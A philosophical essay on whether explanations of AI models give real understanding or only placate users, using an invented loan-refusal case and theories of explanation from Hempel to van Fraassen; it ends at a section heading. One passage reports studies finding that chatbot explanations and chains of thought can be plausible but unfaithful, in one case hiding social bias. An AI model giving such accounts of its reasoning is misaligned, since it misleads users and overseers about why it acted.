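# Do explanations of AI models give understanding, or only reassurance? The pragmatic side of explanation

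## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field of research that tries to make AI models' outputs understandable to people. The aim is old. MYCIN, an early medical program that helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs, could answer questions about its own advice (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024, *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*). It could do so fairly easily because it worked from written rules. Most models today learn from data and have no written rules to show. A large neural network contains billions of numbers, and the engineers who trained it cannot tell from them why it produced one output rather than another. Researchers have therefore built methods that generate explanations for such models. People who receive these explanations can seldom check them against the model, so understanding it may feel much the same as merely being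 content to stop asking.

An invented loan case makes the difference visible. A bank uses a model that approves a loan if the applicant's income is at least 40 (thousand a year) and her debt ratio is at most 0.3, or if she has a guarantor. An applicant with an income of 38, a debt ratio of 0.45 and no guarantor applies, and the bank refuses. She asks why. The bank could send her any of these replies:

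- (A) "Your application did not meet the model's criteria."
- (B) "Your income is below 40."
- (C) "You would have been approved with income of at least 40 and a debt ratio of at most 0.3, or with a guarantor."

All of them are true. If she gets B, she may well earn another two thousand, apply again and be refused again because her debt ratio still fails. C would have spared her that. A gives her nothing to act on. Real banks also have to choose which explanation to give. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto by nineteen researchers, points out that US credit law obliges lenders to give customers clear reasons for a refusal, which gets harder as the models get more complex.

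Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and what someone offers to explain it the explanans. Here the explanandum is the refusal. The loan model is so small that explanans C restates its entire rule. Nobody can do that for a network with billions of parameters, so people use the methods below instead.

### What people get when they ask

Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that they produce an explanation after the fact for a model that was not designed to be readable. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score that is supposed to show how much it contributed to the output. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to the copies closest to the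 original. The weights in this sum are the explanation. For a model that diagnoses flu, they might show that a patient's sneezing and headache counted towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that average and the actual output among the features. Each feature's share is the change in the expected prediction when its value is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint payoff among players.

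The SHAP scores for the loan model can be worked out by hand. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. For simplicity, we compare the applicant with one approved customer instead of an average over many. This customer has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 0.2 and no guarantor. We replace the customer's values with the applicant's, one at a time. The approval turns into a refusal as soon as either income or debt ratio changes, so whichever changes first accounts for the whole change. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each scores −1/2. The guarantor scores 0 because neither person has one. If the approved customer did have a guarantor, the refusal would appear only once the guarantor had been removed and one of the other two values had changed. The scores would then be −2/3 for the guarantor and −1/6 each for income and debt ratio.

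Both sets of scores are correct, but an applicant who saw only the set with the zero could easily conclude, wrongly, that a guarantor would not have helped her. Longo and colleagues list this sensitivity to the chosen baseline among the technical limitations of attribution methods. It also means that the explanation the applicant reads already reflects somebody's choice of comparison.

For images, the scores are shown as a heat map over the picture. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, observes that a heat map shows which areas matter but not why. A viewer who sees a highlighted shovel assumes the network is responding to the shovel as a shovel, but it may be responding to the colour, the shape or some more complicated mixture.

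A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to imitate the opaque one. A global surrogate imitates it over all inputs, as when a decision tree mimics a whole network. A local surrogate, such as LIME's weighted sum, imitates it near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, and they settle for accuracy near one case. Some critics reject this compromise. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* reports what it calls the rationalization objection, that people get a mere rationalization of the output because a separate system produces the explanation.

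Counterfactual explanations state what would have had to be different for the output to change, without imitating the model. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Someone can find such statements by trying different inputs, without knowing how the model works inside. Several may hold at once, and Wachter and colleagues think a varied set will often help more than the single smallest change. C is a set of two counterfactuals. B doesn't contain an "if", but a reader naturally infers a false counterfactual from it (if I earned 40, I would get the loan).

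Chatbot users can also ask the chatbot how it reached an answer. It will produce a fluent account, and many language models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that developers, under pressure to make products friendly, may be making these accounts more convincing but less accurate. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) changed individual concepts in the input to measure what influenced the answers, and found cases in which a model's explanation hid the influence of social bias.

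Finally, researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the computations inside a trained network. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a model made by Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced it with a feature associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this kind of test as the best available standard because the replacement could have failed, which would have refuted the explanation. They are much more critical of a newer technique, the natural language autoencoder, in which one network turns an internal state into an English description and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. If the second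 network succeeds, the description carries enough information to identify the state, but it could do so without explaining how the model works.

### Faithful, plausible, placating

Researchers usually judge all of these using two terms, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to the person who receives it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) adopted both terms from earlier work and urged their colleagues to keep them distinct. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a developer can train a text generator on explanations that humans wrote, attach it to a model, and get persuasive reasons with no guarantee that they have anything to do with the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge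 could read a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistake it for the model's reasoning.

An explanation can also be useful because it reveals an absurd reason. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen examples. LIME showed that one prediction relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation therefore exposed a defect in the dataset that could not be seen from the accuracy figure.

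So how good an explanation seems is poor evidence of how faithful it is. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and exclude human judgement entirely from the evaluation of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject improved user performance as evidence of faithfulness. For example, software could highlight random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions without learning anything about how the model works.

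Faithfulness therefore has to be tested indirectly, for example by deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Such tests also need assumptions. Many heat maps rest on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Even the loan model violates it, because raising the applicant's income to 40 has no effect while her debt ratio is 0.45 but would secure the loan if the ratio were 0.3. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg advised asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful.

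B is a good reason to take that advice. It is true, it matches something in the model, and it is convincing because everyone knows that banks care about income. But it misleads by reporting one failed condition and omitting how the conditions combine. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a related but worse case. A bank tells an applicant that a higher income, ten more years in the job and a much smaller loan would have brought approval, but deliberately withholds another true counterfactual, that being a man would have been enough on its own.

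A fails in another way. Placation means ending someone's demand for an explanation without enabling her to infer or do anything more about the system. If the applicant reads A and stops asking, the bank has placated her. Psychologists use a related term, placebic explanation, for a statement that has the form of an explanation but no useful content. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that Langer and colleagues found that people notice when an explanation is missing but may be satisfied by a placebic one. "Placebic" describes the statement, while "placation" describes its effect on the person who receives it, so either can occur without the other. An applicant who writes back to complain has received a placebic explanation but has not been placated. A customer who gives up because she cannot make sense of a table of SHAP scores has been placated, even though the table has plenty of content.

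### Kinds of understanding, and the feeling of it

Understanding-why is grasping why a particular output occurred, for example that a loan applicant was rejected because she failed the income test and the debt test and had no guarantor. Objectual understanding is grasping how a whole system works and how its parts depend on one another, for example that the two tests count only together and that a guarantor makes both irrelevant. Functional understanding is knowing which inputs go with which outputs, without knowing how the system links them. A clerk who has watched thousands of loan decisions may predict the next one very well with no idea what the software does.

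Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a small scale. Someone who has heard on television that greenhouse gases cause global warming knows why the earth is warming. But he can't say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures, because that depends on how the atmosphere works in general. Páez has a low opinion of functional understanding, which he compares to trusting an oracle: regularities in past data may fail on new data, and a person who knows only the regularities will not foresee the failure. But the later manifesto, which Páez co-wrote, allows that functional understanding might be enough for most users in many situations. The loan applicant looks like one of these users. Once she has C, she knows what to change, and it makes no difference to her whether the bank uses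 a rule, a decision tree or a neural network. An auditor who has to say whether the model will still behave sensibly next year faces the problem Páez describes.

The sense of understanding is the feeling of having understood, which is distinct from the three kinds of understanding. It can accompany any of them or occur without them. B can produce this feeling in a reader who thinks, "I see, I earn too little." Martens and colleagues describe an illusion of understanding, as when a doctor follows flawed advice from an AI system because the explanation agrees with what the doctor already believed.

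### What the map of understanding leaves out

Longo and colleagues set out the answers philosophers have given to whether understanding requires true explanations. The traditional view is that only true explanations can provide understanding, a requirement known as factivity. Some philosophers, prominently Catherine Elgin, hold that a distorted or false account can also lead to understanding. Others take a middle position and allow some of the information to be false, but not all of it. If the bank had sent C with a misprint giving the income threshold as 41, a strict factivist would deny that the applicant understood her refusal on that basis, while someone in the middle could call the error peripheral.

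The manifesto reports that there is no consensus on which answer suits AI, but it calls the conceptual map of the problem "now quite clear". In its view, the remaining work depends largely on psychological evidence and on what new XAI methods bring.

That seems too quick. The three answers differ over truth, and A, B and C are all true. A map with truth as its only axis therefore puts them at the same point, even though one is empty, one misleads and one helps. The map leaves out the person who asks, the person who explains, and what each of them wants. Longo and colleagues discuss audiences elsewhere in the manifesto, but as part of designing good explanations, separately from the question of what understanding requires.

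*GFGE* (2026), a proposal for unifying XAI methods, notes that a request for explanation may seek a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change or a global pattern, and that the recipient's beliefs and background knowledge shape what counts as an answer. "Why did you refuse me?" might mean "why me and not my neighbour?" or "what can I fix by March?" Background knowledge can even turn B from a misleading explanation into an excellent one, though the model, the refusal and the wording stay the same. If the applicant had already known about the debt limit and arranged to clear her debts, "your income is below 40" would have told her exactly what was left to do.

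The explainer has interests too. C discloses the bank's thresholds, but Wachter and colleagues note that companies want to protect trade secrets and stop people from gaming their systems. Martens and colleagues list several purposes for AI explanations, including getting people to accept a system, justifying single decisions, exposing errors and improving the model. A bank that mainly wants fewer complaints might be satisfied with A if it reduces them.

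How much of this belongs to explanation itself, and how much is only packaging, is what divides the following five views.

- An explanation holds between an event and whatever accounts for it, whether or not anyone understands it.
- An explanation answers a particular person's question, so the same true sentence can be a good explanation for one asker and a bad one for another.
- Explanations of opaque models only placate, because they offer people a convincing story in place of the model's actual workings.
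- Useful falsehoods can give real understanding of a model, much as a subway map with the wrong distances gives real understanding of a rail network.
- Explanations of AI serve ends other than understanding, such as contesting a decision or obtaining a better one, and people should judge them by how well they serve those ends.

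## The view that an explanation holds whether or not anyone understands it

In 1348, learned doctors blamed the plague on the planets and bad air, but bacteria were causing it. Nobody understood the epidemic, yet it seems natural to say that the bacteria explained it. Objectivists about explanation take this literally. They think an explanation is correct because of how it relates to the event, whether or not anyone finds it convincing or even comprehensible. Understanding is different, as de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) point out, because it requires someone who understands.

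The classic version is Carl Hempel's. In 1948 he and Paul Oppenheim proposed that we explain an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "involving laws"). An explanation has this form:

- L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ: general laws
- C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ: the particular facts of the case
- Therefore E: a sentence describing what happened

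The deduction must be valid, it must depend on at least one of the laws, and all the premises must be true. For example, magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has put a magnet near a steel ball, so the ball rolls towards it. The loan refusal has the same form if we let the bank's rule stand in for a law. The rule, an income of 38, a debt ratio of 0.45 and the lack of a guarantor together entail that the bank refuses the loan.

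No person appears in this schema. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, counts Hempel among the philosophers who dismissed understanding as a subjective state that nobody could analyse rigorously.

One well-known problem with Hempel's model is that it allows explanations to run backwards. Suppose the bank refuses someone with a debt ratio of 0.2 and no guarantor. We can deduce from the rule that her income is below 40, but the refusal doesn't explain her income. In 1984, Wesley Salmon tried to fix this by requiring explanations to give causes. He thought that to explain an event is to show how it fits into the causal structure of the world, which consists of causal processes and the interactions between them. A causal process, such as a moving ball, can carry a mark like a scratch along with it, while a moving shadow can't. Noise-cancelling headphones work by an interaction between sound waves of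 opposite phase.

This view appeals to anyone worried about explanations that only placate people. If an explanation only had to satisfy the person who asked for it, the bank's empty reply A ("Your application did not meet the model's criteria") would become an explanation as soon as the applicant accepted it. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, observes that scientists and laypeople alike treat the feeling of understanding as a cue that an explanation is correct. An objectivist has a standard of correctness independent of that feeling, and so can say when the feeling is misleading.

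### Where understanding comes in

In 1974, Michael Friedman objected to Hempel that a theory of explanation should show how explanations give us understanding. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* starts from this challenge. Philosophers since Friedman have tried to meet it while keeping psychology out of explanation itself.

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, defends what he calls the simple view, that you understand a phenomenon scientifically if and only if you grasp a correct explanation of it. Creationists who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year feel that they understand the canyon, and may have mastered every detail of their story, but Strevens says they don't understand it, because the story is wrong. So the standards for correct explanation come first, and understanding has to meet them. Peter Lipton had argued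 that understanding is possible without explanation. For example, someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may come to understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards without being able to put it into words. Strevens replies that she has grasped an explanation that she can't articulate.

Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), thinks that knowledge can take the place of grasping. He calls all the correct explanations of something, together with the relations between them, its explanatory nexus. Other things being equal, someone who grasps more of the nexus understands the thing better, so an atmospheric physicist understands why the sky is blue better than her first-year student does. In *EMU Defended* he considers the blunter thesis that philosophers can capture everything of interest about scientific understanding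 "without loss" by studying how we know explanations.

Khalifa does admit that the inquirer's interests partly determine which explanatory features are relevant. He also thinks that context sets how much a person must know before we say she understands. For example, he knows little about why his car moves beyond the fact that he presses the pedal, which is enough for driving but useless in a repair shop.

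### Eleven million numbers and a mammogram

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, apply the objectivist view to AI. They start from a common belief that models become less explainable as they become more accurate, because accuracy tends to require complexity. If we also need an explanation to judge whether to trust a model, then we are least able to trust the most accurate models, which seems odd.

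Erasmus and colleagues argue that a phenomenon remains just as explainable however complicated its explanation becomes. They call this the indefeasibility thesis. Suppose a phenomenon follows from a law and some facts. If we replace the law with a hundred laws that jointly entail it, the argument becomes much longer, but it is still valid and its premises are still true, so it still fits Hempel's schema. Likewise, a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. They admit that the longer explanation may be worse. They even accept a well-known example in which someone explains why salt dissolved and adds the irrelevant remark that the salt had a hex on it. They consider this a bad explanation, but still an explanation.

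Their example is a neural network that classifies breast tissue on mammograms by density, which matters because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. The researchers who built it had 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, and used 41,479 of the images for training. The network sorts tissue into four categories, from fatty to dense. It agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time in testing and 90% of the time in a clinic. Suppose it classifies an image as dense. The deductive explanation goes like this:

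1. Write down the image as a list of numbers.
2. Write down the network's architecture (here a standard design called ResNet-18, with 18 layers) and all its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted.
3. Calculate the output of each layer from the output of the layer before, ending with a score for each category.
4. Add the rule that the network assigns the image to the category with the highest score.
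5. Deduce that it classifies this image as dense.

The calculation a ResNet-18 performs on an image is a deduction from start to finish, however long it would take to do by hand. The network has about eleven million weights, which would fill 22,000 pages at 500 to a page. One image of the standard size takes roughly 1.8 billion multiplications, so a person who did one every second, without sleeping, would need 57 years.

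The loan model is a small example of the same thing. Let u be 1 if the applicant's income is at least 40, v be 1 if her debt ratio is at most 0.3, and g be 1 if she has a guarantor, and let each be 0 otherwise. The bank's rule is then to approve whenever u + v + 2g ≥ 2, which is a tiny neural network with weights of 1, 1 and 2 and a threshold of 2. Our applicant scores 0, so the bank refuses her. This deduction is as good as the one in words. A reader may need a moment to see from the three weights that a guarantor alone is enough for approval, and could never see such a thing from eleven million weights.

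Erasmus and colleagues think three other philosophical models of explanation apply to the network. A statistical explanation cites the training procedure and data to explain why the classifications are usually accurate. A causal explanation in Salmon's style traces signals through the network's nodes. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce the result, as a biologist would when explaining protein synthesis.

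### Páez's objections

Páez thinks the thesis is either trivial or false. If "explanation" means the causes themselves, known or unknown, every output has one. If it means a true description that somebody can provide, he thinks deep neural networks often don't have one.

Some philosophers, such as Carl Craver, hold that explanations are things in the world and that they "just are". Erasmus and colleagues had already rejected this trivial reading of their thesis. They say it would protect the thesis but make it irrelevant, since people who call for explainable AI aren't calling for explanations in that sense. Their own thesis is about the explanations that researchers actually give, so the dispute is about whether a true description of the network is available.

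Páez writes that the true description of a deep network is "forever inaccessible to human subjects", because we can't verify which weights the network is using. He relies on a textbook point about identifiability. A model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters, and deep networks usually fail this test. The point is correct, but Páez seems to confuse finding a model from data with describing a model one already has. Doubling the numbers in the little loan network, so that the weights are 2, 2 and 4 and the threshold is 4, doesn't change any of its decisions. Somebody who sees only the decisions can never tell which version the bank has, but an employee can open the file and look. The computer has to read the weights every time it runs the network, and anyone with access can copy them exactly. If a company keeps the file secret, outsiders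 can't see the weights, but only because the company won't show them.

His objection about laws is better. Hempel required laws to be general and said that a finite list of particular facts doesn't qualify, and a list of one network's weights looks like such a list. But the problem is mostly where Erasmus and colleagues put the weights. We could move them to the C lines with the other particular facts, as an astronomer would do with the masses and positions of the planets. The general premises would then state how any network of this design calculates its outputs, whatever its weights. Someone might still object that these premises are mathematics and engineering rather than laws of nature. That would be a reason to call the result a mathematical explanation, which is also a respectable kind.

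Páez also doubts that a network's inputs determine its outputs, as Hempel's deduction requires. If you train a network again, it may well give a different answer for the same applicant. But with the weights fixed, the same input gives the same output, unless the developers have added randomness, as they commonly do in chatbots. In that case the random numbers can go into the premises. Páez himself relies on the consistency of a trained model when he argues against the statistical explanation, saying that such a model "does not behave stochastically".

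That argument against the statistical explanation succeeds. Hempel's statistical model was meant to explain individual events, such as one patient's cancer, by showing that they were probable. Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain a classifier's overall accuracy. Knowing that a network is usually right doesn't explain how it reached a particular result. Erasmus and colleagues also never say how facts about training could serve as statistical laws.

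Finally, Páez argues that causal talk about networks is only an analogy. In his view, the nodes pass numbers to one another, and numbers aren't physical causes. The real causes are electrical, and each run of a program may use different parts of the hardware. He is right that the nodes and signals, described purely as mathematics, don't meet Salmon's physical criteria. But a calculation doesn't become causally irrelevant because many circuits can perform it. On any given run some circuit performs it, and if an engineer changes a stored weight, the output may change. Biologists also explain things at a level above the physics, and *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends that AI researchers borrow their strategies. As Páez himself suggests, a theory that defines causes by what happens when we intervene would suit networks much better than Salmon's. Erasmus and colleagues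 had declined to rely on such a theory because they thought it brought in pragmatic requirements, for example that an explanation be deeper or more satisfying.

So at least the deductive explanation survives, with some repairs. Páez also objects that even if we could see every weight, we wouldn't know how to interpret the weights in terms of the original inputs, because the effect of each input depends on all the others. This is true and important, but it shows that the description is unintelligible, when he needed to show that it was untrue or unavailable. He proposes that we stop talking about explanation and aim directly for understanding.

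### What the weights don't explain

Even if the weights explain why the network classified one mammogram as dense, we might want to explain other things. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) suggests sorting explanations of machine learning by what they explain and what they use to explain it. Erasmus and colleagues use the trained model to explain a single output. One can also use the way the model was trained to explain its overall pattern of inputs and outputs, or probe that pattern with new data and without access to the model's internals.

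Some of the most interesting questions are about networks in general. The mammogram classifier did well on new images, as such networks often do, even though it has around 270 weights for every training image. A model with that much freedom might be expected to memorise its training images and fail on new ones. Räz says nobody has a satisfactory explanation yet of why these networks succeed. The 22,000 pages wouldn't help much, since they describe only one such network. Mathematicians have proved related results about simplified networks, but Räz regards these as "how-possibly" explanations, which show how something could happen without establishing that it happens that way in real networks.

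Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022), argues against the indefeasibility thesis by appealing to the value of generality. On Philip Kitcher's theory, we explain by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument, as Newton did for planets, tides and projectiles. The mammogram network needs a vast number of premises and supports conclusions only about breast tissue, so on this theory its complexity does count against it.

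Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a less unifying derivation is still an explanation, just a less impressive one. They add that AI research has unifying patterns of its own, since engineers use the same training methods and the same ResNet-18 design for many different tasks. The second point is fair, but the first seems too generous. Kitcher counted only the derivations in the best unifying set as explanations, partly to exclude cases like the hexed salt. If derivations from any unifying set count, the one that cites the hex counts too.

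Räz rejects the thesis more directly. He says that citing the entire history behind an output, including the model, the training process and the data, "is not an explanation", because nobody could take it in. He thinks an explanation must be grounded in facts and graspable, at least by people with the right training. He adds that fitting Hempel's schema does little to show that an explanation is good, since some bad explanations fit it too.

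The definition of "explanation" has practical consequences. If a model's weights explain its output, a lender that owes its customers an explanation could send them the weights. Erasmus and colleagues would surely be unhappy with that outcome, and they could object on their own theory that the customers would have an explanation but no understanding. They argue that understanding requires an explanation but also depends on the person, so complexity can prevent it.

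### From having an explanation to grasping it

Erasmus and colleagues propose a further step, interpretation, which they define as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. We might explain only one output instead of all of them, or replace the network with a decision tree that behaves similarly. This fits much of what XAI researchers do, but it has limits, some of which Erasmus and colleagues point out. A tree that imitates a useful network accurately tends to be enormous, and a smaller tree is less accurate. Even an equivalent description may not help, just as a person can understand an English sentence but not its exact translation.

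Erasmus and colleagues say that something is an explanation if it accurately maps onto the world. But a small decision tree that imitates a neural network imperfectly will sometimes describe a calculation that the network didn't perform. Either they have to loosen their standard of accuracy, or some of their interpretations are not explanations.

Strevens better explains what the reader of the weights is missing. Someone might know Newton's laws and have heard from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but not see how. Strevens says she knows a correct explanation of Kepler's laws and still doesn't understand them. A radiologist is in the same position if she receives the network's weights and an engineer's assurance that they entail "dense". Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, adds that grasping a property means being able to recognise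 instances of it. He describes a biology student who has learned by rote when to use each formula for "effective population", an adjusted population size that makes simple models more accurate. The student gets the right answers without really knowing why the adjustment is necessary. The radiologist understands even less, because she doesn't know what any of the eleven million weights is for.

An objectivist can criticise the list of weights without appealing to the limits of human memory or time. One of Khalifa's conditions on a correct explanation is that it make a difference to what it explains. Engineers can often delete a large share of a trained network's weights with little effect on its accuracy, so many of the weights probably made no difference to how it classified this mammogram. Erasmus and colleagues say that the complexity of accurate networks isn't irrelevant in the way the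 hex is, but much of it may be irrelevant to how a network classifies any single image. A shorter explanation that kept only what made a difference would be better even for a reader with unlimited patience.

But whether the missing guarantor made a difference to the loan refusal depended on which approved customer we compared the applicant with, and nothing in the loan model determines that choice.

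## The view that an explanation answers a particular person's question

Suppose the applicant asks the bank, "Why did you refuse me when you approved Anna, who has no guarantor either?" and then, "Why did you refuse me when you approved Ben, who has one?" The missing guarantor matters to the second answer but not to the first, because the questions are different. Philosophers who start from the idea that an explanation depends on the question hold pragmatic theories of explanation. The term comes from the study of language, where pragmatics covers whatever depends on who is speaking, to whom, and why.

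The best-known pragmatic theory is van Fraassen's, in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980). Hempel had treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact, and van Fraassen adds the context in which somebody asks for the explanation. In his view, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions.

### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

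Van Fraassen's main example is "Why is this conductor warped?" The words alone don't settle what the speaker wants to know. The context has to supply three things:

- The topic, P, is the proposition she is asking about, here that the conductor is warped.
- The contrast class, X, contains the topic and the alternatives she has in mind. She may wonder why this conductor is warped rather than that one, or why it is warped rather than straight.
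- The relevance relation, R, is the respect in which she wants a reason. She may want the events that led up to the warping, the standing conditions that made it possible, or the function that a warped conductor serves in the power station.

The question is then the triple Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩, and a direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives this answer claims that P and A are true and that the other members of X are false. A must also bear the relation R to the topic and its contrast class. Van Fraassen thinks "because" signals only this relevance, not a special connection in nature.

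The analysis also shows why some why-questions deserve no answer. Only a small proportion of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis. If John has paresis and his brothers don't, we can explain the difference by pointing out that only he had syphilis. But if someone asks why John got it rather than all the other people with untreated syphilis, we have no medical answer, and van Fraassen would reject the question. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, adds a case from physics. Newton's contemporaries wanted to know the cause of gravity, but as his theory kept succeeding, physicists gradually stopped treating this as a question they had to answer.

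Van Fraassen also hoped to solve the problem of explanations that run backwards. He tells a story about a tower whose shadow spoils tea on a terrace. The owner says he chose the height to honour Marie Antoinette, and in his version the height explains the length of the shadow. A maid says the owner killed his lover on that spot and built the tower so that its shadow would reach the terrace where he had first declared his love. Van Fraassen thinks that in her version the shadow explains the height.

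The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* traces to Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon, is that the owner's desire for a long shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. The reply seems right. Imagine someone who turns down overtime to keep her income below 40. She wants a bank to refuse her, because a public loan scheme accepts only people whom a bank has refused. Her desire to be refused explains her income, though we might say loosely that the refusal does. She kept her income down before the bank decided, and she would have done so even if a clerk had then approved her by mistake.

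An objectivist can accept much of this theory. Hempel never denied that people are curious about different things, and a contrast class only clarifies what someone is curious about. He would have a problem only if interests still mattered after we had fully specified what needs explaining. The relevance relation seems to make interests matter in this way, since two people can agree on the topic and the contrast class and still disagree about what counts as a reason.

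### Explanation by the stars

In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, Kitcher and Salmon (1987) admire the theory as an account of how people ask and answer questions, but they object that van Fraassen places no limits on R. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another date, and lets R be astral influence. An accurate description of the planets' positions then counts as an answer.

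They also have a general argument, which needs no astrology:

1. Take any two true propositions, A and B. Let B be "the bank refused the loan" and A be "the branch manager owns a cat".
2. Let the contrast class contain just B and its negation.
3. Let R be the relation that A bears to B and this contrast class, and that nothing else bears to anything.
4. The question ⟨B, X, R⟩ now has exactly one direct answer: the bank refused the loan because the branch manager owns a cat.

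So any truth can explain any other. R may look like a cheat, but van Fraassen's definitions don't forbid it.

Cani defends van Fraassen by pointing to the background knowledge that people bring to a conversation. Van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Neither astral influence nor the manager's cat is relevant in today's science, so a scientific question can't have either as its relevance relation.

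This does rule out explanations that appeal to the stars. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it makes what counts as an explanation depend mostly on what scientists currently accept, and it gives no guidance when they agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains anything. XAI has many disagreements like this. For example, people accept the arithmetic behind a SHAP score but dispute whether the score explains the output. Kitcher and Salmon conclude that van Fraassen must accept either that anything can count as an explanation or that explanations have some objective merit, which he would prefer to do without.

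### Full marks for the empty reply

The bank's empty reply, A ("Your application did not meet the model's criteria"), is harder to exclude than astrology, because it is true and no science conflicts with it. Van Fraassen proposes ways to judge how good an answer is, although he is less confident in them than in the rest of his theory. We can use them to compare A with B ("Your income is below 40") and C (the full list of what would have secured approval).

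He asks how probable the answer is, given what we already know. We know that the bank follows its model and that it refused the loan, so A is certain. B and C are more specific, so there are more ways they could be wrong.

He also asks how strongly the answer favours the topic over its alternatives, setting aside our knowledge of the outcome. An answer gets the highest marks if it implies the topic when combined with background theory. Answer A implies it, because the bank refuses everyone who fails the model's criteria. C does too, but B doesn't, since an applicant with a low income might have a guarantor.

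Finally, he asks whether one answer "screens off" another, which means that once we know the first, the second makes no difference to the probability of the topic. In his example, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, but only because women tend to apply to departments that reject more people. If Janet applied to the history department, that screens off the fact that she is a woman. In the same way, once we know that the applicant failed the model's criteria, her income makes no further difference to whether the bank refused her, so A screens off B but not the reverse.

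A therefore beats B by all of these standards and does at least as well as C. Van Fraassen could reply that the applicant wanted to hear about her own finances, so A bears the wrong relation to her question and isn't an answer to it. This is surely right. But the bank could claim it thought she was asking whether the refusal followed the model or was a clerk's mistake, and A answers that question very well. Van Fraassen leaves the choice of relevance relation to the context, and here the bank and the applicant disagree about what the context is, so his theory can't exclude placation without some further restriction.

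### Explaining as something people do

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Peter Achinstein bases his theory on the act of explaining. The theory is "illocutionary", a term philosophers of language use for what someone does in saying something, such as promising or warning. On his account, a person who explains something speaks in order to make it understandable. She must believe that her words correctly answer the question, and she must intend her audience to understand by coming to know that the answer is correct.

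*The Pragmatic Character of Explanation* (Achinstein, 1984) argues that van Fraassen's theory isn't really pragmatic. The objection is understandable, because once we have fixed the topic, the contrast class and the relevance relation, it no longer matters who is speaking or listening. Achinstein thinks the speaker and listener do matter when we call an explanation good. His example is Ernest Rutherford, who in 1911 explained how particles scatter from atoms by proposing that atoms have a nucleus. According to Cani, Achinstein holds that this explanation succeeded partly because physicists at the time believed they should look for such explanations in the microscopic structure of matter.

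The required intention excludes some placation. If the bank sends A merely to get rid of the applicant, it isn't trying to make the refusal understandable, so it hasn't explained anything. But a clerk may send the same letter in the sincere belief that it will help, and the applicant learns just as little. Software such as LIME makes the difficulty worse, because it has no intentions and the people who installed it may never see the weights it produces for a particular customer. To find out whether the applicant understands the refusal, we have to look at what she can do after reading the letter.

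### Explanation as a gain in inference

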